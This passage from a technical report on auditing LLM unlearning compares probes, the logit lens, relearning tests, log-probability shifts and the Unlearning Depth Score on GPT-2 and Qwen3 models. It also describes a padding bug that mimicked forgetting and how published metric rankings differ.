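3. Perplexity on ordinary sentences is at most 1.2 times the original model's.

The frozen-layer models met these conditions easily, but the ordinary unlearning methods often failed to. Gradient difference never met them on either model, and RMU never did on GPT-2. On Qwen3, RMU barely met them after Kaleem extended its training from 600 to 1,500 steps. NPO met them in two of three runs on GPT-2. For NPO on Qwen3, Kaleem raised the perplexity limit to 1.35 after the first attempt failed.

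### Where probes and relearning disagree

Counting correct answers barely separated the frozen-layer models from a never-taught model (AUROC 0.51 to 0.58). The next table gives the AUROC against a never-taught model for the other diagnostics. The probe results are for the last layer, except for NPO on GPT-2, where the range covers every layer Kaleem probed. The logit-lens score is the correct city's highest log-probability in the middle layers.

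| Diagnostic | Frozen-layer models | NPO, GPT-2 | NPO, Qwen3 | RMU, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.81–0.89 | 0.52–0.61 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Logit lens | 0.88–1.00 | 0.51–0.55 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Relearning gain | 0.65–0.80 | 0.61–0.69 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |
| Log-probability of the answer | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 |

Probes, the logit lens and relearning all detected the knowledge in the frozen-layer models. This was an easy case for the logit lens because the frozen layers and the unembedding were unchanged from the original model. The knowledge could be harder to detect after a method that changes how the middle layers represent a city.

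For the ordinary unlearning methods, Kaleem concludes that probes and relearning lead to opposite conclusions. The evidence is strong for RMU. Probes predicted the forget-set cities with 10 per cent accuracy, the same as for the never-taught model, but the relearning AUROC was 0.82. The logit lens also showed a trace of the answers in the middle layers. An auditor who stopped when probe accuracy fell to chance would therefore have missed knowledge that a little fine-tuning brought back.

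The evidence is weaker for NPO. On Qwen3, Kaleem interprets a probe AUROC of 0.57 to 0.62 as matching a never-taught model and a relearning AUROC of 0.58 to 0.61 as much faster relearning, although the two ranges are almost the same. With 48 people in each group, chance can easily move an AUROC 0.06 away from 0.5. Treating the two results differently may be justified, because models that certainly kept the facts reached only 0.65 to 0.80 on relearning but at least 0.81 on probes, so a value of 0.60 is closer to a known positive on relearning than on probes. But Kaleem ran the relearning test on only one never-taught model, so we don't know how much its result varies between retrainings.

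Kaleem also places the models on a scale where the never-taught model is 0 and the original is 1. On Qwen3, the relearning gain was 0.70 to 0.84 for NPO and 3.2 for RMU, which would mean RMU's model relearned three times as well as the original. The original already answered every forget-set question, so it had little room to improve. Kaleem warns that this scale is unstable when the two reference models barely differ, so the AUROCs are safer to rely on.

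Relearning may be fast because the weights stay close to the original model's, even when a linear probe can no longer recover the city from the hidden states. Kaleem did not test this directly.

### Separating over-suppression from damage

The AUROCs of 0.10 to 0.17 in the last row of the table are far below 0.5 because every unlearned model gave the correct city a much lower log-probability than the never-taught model did. An audit that flagged only suspiciously high probabilities would have passed all the unlearned models.

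The never-taught models gave the correct city a mean log-probability of −9.0 on GPT-2 and −11.4 on Qwen3, well below the −2.5 that an even spread over twelve cities would give. They had learned from other people's facts that a city comes next, and they probably often gave a wrong one high probability. A developer who calculates a target from the number of plausible answers could therefore set it several nats too high.

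The controls show how much of the extra drop was general damage. The second column of the next table gives the drop for control people relative to a never-taught model, and the third gives the additional drop for the forget set. All values are in nats.

| Model | Drop for controls | Additional drop for forget set | Total for forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 11 layers frozen | −14.1 | −22.7 | −36.8 |
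| GPT-2, 9 layers frozen | −10.0 | −8.6 | −18.6 |
| GPT-2, NPO, second run | −16.8 | −9.7 | −26.5 |
| Qwen3, 27 layers frozen, two runs | −20.6 and −21.4 | −38.8 and −39.4 | −59.4 and −60.8 |
| Qwen3, 21 layers frozen | −13.4 | −44.3 | −57.7 |
| Qwen3, NPO, three runs | −10.0 to −14.6 | −13.2 to −31.5 | −23.2 to −46.1 |
| Qwen3, RMU | −1.2 | −6.7 | −7.8 |

More than half of NPO's drop on GPT-2 was general damage, while most of its drop on Qwen3 was specific to the forget set. Kaleem found no clear general damage from RMU, since the 95 per cent interval for the controls (−3.9 to +1.5) includes zero. RMU still pushed the forgotten answers below the never-taught level, although it trains hidden states rather than answer probabilities. The additional drop for the forget set was clearly different from zero in every unlearned model.

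Comparing log-probabilities with those of a never-taught model is therefore a sensitive test of whether unlearning has returned a model to the never-taught state, and it takes little compute. It is much less useful for telling whether the knowledge is still there. On Qwen3, the frozen-layer models had the largest drops, yet they certainly kept the facts. The experiment also had no unlearned model that was known to have lost the facts completely, so a model that had really forgotten them might fail the test too.

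### Why the 1.5 drift rule failed

An earlier, unpublished version of Kaleem's study measured how far hidden states moved from the original model's, relative to their length. This distance is closely related to the cosine. The study treated unlearning as specific to the forget set if the distance was at least 1.5 times as large for people in the forget set as for the controls.

Kaleem tested the rule on a known case of removal. LEACE is a formula that edits hidden states to remove everything a linear classifier could use to predict a chosen property, here the city. After LEACE, probe accuracy was zero at every layer. (Guessing would give 8 per cent, but a probe with no information can do worse, because leaving a person out of its training data makes that person's city slightly rarer there.)

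| Case | Drift ratio | Verdict of the 1.5 rule |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE, GPT-2, all layers | 1.08–1.40 | Rejected |
| LEACE, Qwen3, blocks 14 and 19 | 1.45 | Rejected |
| LEACE, Qwen3, block 21 upward | 1.56–1.83 | Accepted |
| Qwen3 with 27 layers frozen, last layer | 1.60 | Accepted |
| RMU, Qwen3 | 2.9–3.4 | Accepted |
| NPO, Qwen3 | 1.04–1.24 | Rejected |
| Never-taught, GPT-2 | 1.02–1.26 | Rejected |

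The rule wrongly rejected a proven linear erasure on GPT-2 and wrongly accepted a Qwen3 model that still had the facts in its 27 frozen layers. It also rejected the GPT-2 model that had never been taught the facts, so no threshold near 1.5 would have worked for GPT-2.

A made-up example shows why distance is a poor guide. Suppose every hidden state has length 10 and the part that encodes the city has length 1. Erasing that part moves a forget-set hidden state by 10 per cent of its length. The same erasure might move the control people's hidden states by 8 per cent, because the model also predicts a city for them. The ratio is 1.25, so a complete erasure fails the rule. Now suppose another method adds the same shift of length 4 to every forget-set hidden state and the same shift of length 2 to every control. The ratio is 2, so this method passes, even though it preserves all the differences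 between forget-set people, including those that encode their cities. The cosine can fail for the same reason.

### A padding error that resembled forgetting

Kaleem reports two software errors that affected the earlier version's results. When software processes several prompts together, it adds filler tokens to the shorter ones so that all have the same length. Kaleem's code put the filler first without correcting the token positions that GPT-2 uses, so the model processed the shorter prompts as if they started later in the text.

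For one forget-set prompt, the original model's log-probability for the correct city was −0.0012 when Kaleem ran the prompt alone and −3.94 in a padded batch. The probability fell from 99.9 per cent to 1.9 per cent without any change to the model. Someone who saw only the second number could mistake it for successful unlearning. Across all the prompts, this padded-batch error lowered the original model's measured accuracy from 100 per cent to 38 per cent on the forget set and 33 per cent on the retain set.

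The other error affected the hidden states, which Kaleem had extracted with a start-of-text token that was not used during fine-tuning. After correcting both errors, Kaleem chose all the checkpoints again. A simple way to catch the padding error is to run the original model on the same prompt alone and in a batch, since the two results should be practically identical.

The corrected study is still small, with one author, two small models and 48 people in the forget set, and every fact is a single token. Freezing the lower layers is only one way to hide knowledge, and others may be harder to detect.

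### The Unlearning Depth Score

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, turn patching into a score for how much of a fact unlearning has erased. They mark the words that carry the fact in each forget-set answer and use teacher forcing:

1. Run the original model and record the log-probability of each marked token.
2. In the first stage, replace the original's hidden states at one layer with the never-taught model's, only at the positions that predict the marked tokens. Measure the average fall in log-probability. Repeat this for every layer, and keep the layers where the fall exceeds 0.05 nats.
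3. In the second stage, do the same with the unlearned model's hidden states.
4. At each layer kept, divide the second fall by the first, and limit the result to between 0 and 1.
5. Average these ratios, giving more weight to layers with a larger fall in the first stage.

A score of 0 means the unlearned model's hidden states work as well as the original's. A score of 1 means they lower the answer's probability at least as much as the never-taught model's hidden states do.

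In one example, the fact to be forgotten is that an invented author writes historical fiction. The unlearned model was trained to prefer the answer "I don't know". The table shows five of the sixteen layers, with the logit lens ratio for comparison.

| Layer | Fall with never-taught states | Fall with unlearned states | Patching ratio | Logit-lens ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0 | 1 |
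| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 | 1 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 | 1 |
| 15 (last) | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 | 0.254 |

Over all the layers, the score is 0.209 with patching and 0.801 with the logit lens. Lee and colleagues explain that unlearning distorted the middle-layer hidden states, so applying the unembedding to them no longer revealed the answer, but the original model's later layers could still recover it. At the last layer, only the rescaling and the unembedding remain, so the two methods give the same result. The fall there, 0.44 nats, is essentially the ordinary log-probability shift with its sign reversed. It is about a quarter of the 1.71 nats for the never-taught model, so in this case the log-probability shift would also have revealed incomplete forgetting.

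Patching has a similar weakness to the logit lens. If unlearning rotated every hidden state by a quarter turn, the original model's later layers would probably produce nonsense, and the score would be close to 1 even though all the information was still there. A low score is therefore stronger evidence that knowledge remains than a high score is that it was removed.

Lee and colleagues also tested the score on Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters that had learned only part of the forget set. Models that had missed 10 per cent of the set scored 0.10 to 0.15, and those that had missed half scored 0.46 to 0.50. This is good evidence that the average score tracks the share of facts a model doesn't know.

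An average can still hide large differences between question types. One model trained to answer "I don't know" averaged 0.076, but it scored 0.624 on yes-or-no questions and below 0.05 on every other type, such as names and book titles. Lee and colleagues suggest that learning to say "I don't know" changes deeper layers for yes-or-no questions, because it partly contradicts the answer, but changes only the output for names.

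The limit of 1 in step 4 means the score can't detect over-suppression. The score also requires a never-taught model. Without one, a developer can run the second stage alone and average the falls. Across 150 unlearned models, this average gave almost the same ranking as the full score, with a rank correlation of 0.994. The developer could use it to tell which of two models had forgotten more, but not whether either had forgotten enough.

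### How the measures ranked

The first broad comparison of unlearning metrics asked mainly whether they were stable. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, tested five:

- perplexity
- the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one
- exact memorisation, the share of answer tokens that the model ranks first under teacher forcing
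- extraction strength, the share of an answer that the model can complete once it has the beginning
- KL divergence between the unlearned and original models

If a model needs the first three tokens of a ten-token answer to complete the rest correctly, its extraction strength is 0.7.

The researchers computed each metric for a range of unlearned models before and after four interventions: jailbreak prompts, reading answers from the middle layers, relearning, and replacing 5 per cent of the tokens with random ones. They considered a metric good if its scores before and after had a strong linear correlation. Extraction strength did best overall. KL divergence behaved much like perplexity, which they attribute to both depending on output probabilities.

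But a metric can be stable and still be wrong. Dorna and colleagues therefore also tested whether metrics could separate the 30 models trained on the forget-set facts from the 30 trained without them. They measured this separation by AUROC and combined it with two tests of stability. In one, they compressed the unlearned models to 4-bit precision. In the other, they fine-tuned the unlearned models once on the forget set and checked whether the metric recovered faster than in a model that was never taught those facts.

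Dorna and colleagues tried a third test that read answers from layer 11 of 16. The models did so badly on it that nearly every metric got a perfect score for stability, and they left the test out of their ranking of metrics.

Lee and colleagues extended this comparison to 20 metrics and 150 models produced by eight unlearning methods. The next table shows the metrics most similar to three of this report's measures, with the best metrics for comparison. The AUROC measures only how well a metric separates models trained with the facts from models trained without them, while the overall place also includes stability.

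| Metric | Related measure | AUROC, Dorna | AUROC, Lee | Place of 12, Dorna | Place of 20, Lee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | Log-probability shift | 0.82 | 0.82 | Joint 5th | Joint 5th |
| Exact memorisation | Rank change | 0.90 | 0.82 | 2nd | Joint 7th |
| CKA | Hidden-state cosine | Not tested | 0.65 | Not tested | 20th |
| Extraction strength | None | 0.92 | 0.89 | 1st | 3rd |
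| Logit lens | None | Not tested | 0.93 | Not tested | 2nd |
| Unlearning Depth Score | None | Not tested | 0.97 | Not tested | 1st |

The result for answer probability applies almost directly to the log-probability shift. When all the models share the same original, the shift subtracts the same number from each model's average log-probability, so their ranking doesn't change. An AUROC of 0.82 is useful but far from reliable for judging a single model.

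Exact memorisation is a looser substitute for rank change. It records whether the correct token ranks first but not how far it has dropped, so a drop from rank 1 to rank 2 counts the same as a drop to rank 50,000. Its AUROC also differed between the two studies, even though they used similar sets of models.

CKA came last because it did poorly at separating models with the facts from models without them, as its insensitivity to individual facts would suggest, and because it changed sharply after brief relearning. Lee and colleagues used it to measure whether unlearning moved a model closer to one that was never taught the facts, while the hidden-state cosine compares the unlearned model with the original. CKA's poor result is therefore a reason for caution about the cosine, but not a direct test of it.

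Neither of the two later studies included KL divergence, and Wang and colleagues tested only its stability. No published study appears to have tested rank change or the raw hidden-state cosine on models known to have kept or never learned the facts. More generally, *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes the failure cases of common unlearning metrics as largely unexplored.

A metric's overall rank depends heavily on how the study scores stability. Dorna and colleagues penalise a metric only when it shows too much recovery, while Lee and colleagues also penalise it for showing too little. The truth ratio separated the models almost equally well in both studies, with an AUROC of 0.95, but it ranked joint 3rd of 12 metrics in Dorna and colleagues' study and 16th of 20 in Lee and colleagues'. Both studies also test each metric's stability only on models that the metric itself classifies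 as unlearned, so the set of test models differs between metrics.

A more serious limitation is that none of the 60 models used to calculate the AUROCs had been through unlearning. They had either learned the facts or not, and a metric can separate those two groups even if it cannot detect suppression. Lee and colleagues suggest a cutoff of 0.77 for the Unlearning Depth Score, based on the same 60 models. In their comparison of methods, the selected NPO model scored 0.62 and the RMU model 0.67, so both would count as having kept some knowledge. For RMU, this agrees with Kaleem's relearning result, though the models and facts were different.

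Lee and colleagues suggest that developers could use their score in place of repeated relearning tests, because it stays stable when a model relearns. Kaleem's results are a good reason not to do this yet. Probes found no more information about the cities in the RMU model's hidden states than in those of a model that was never taught them, but fine-tuning the RMU model on half of the people still brought back cities for the other half. Patching may be more sensitive than probes, but it needs the same check on models known to retain facts they don't output.
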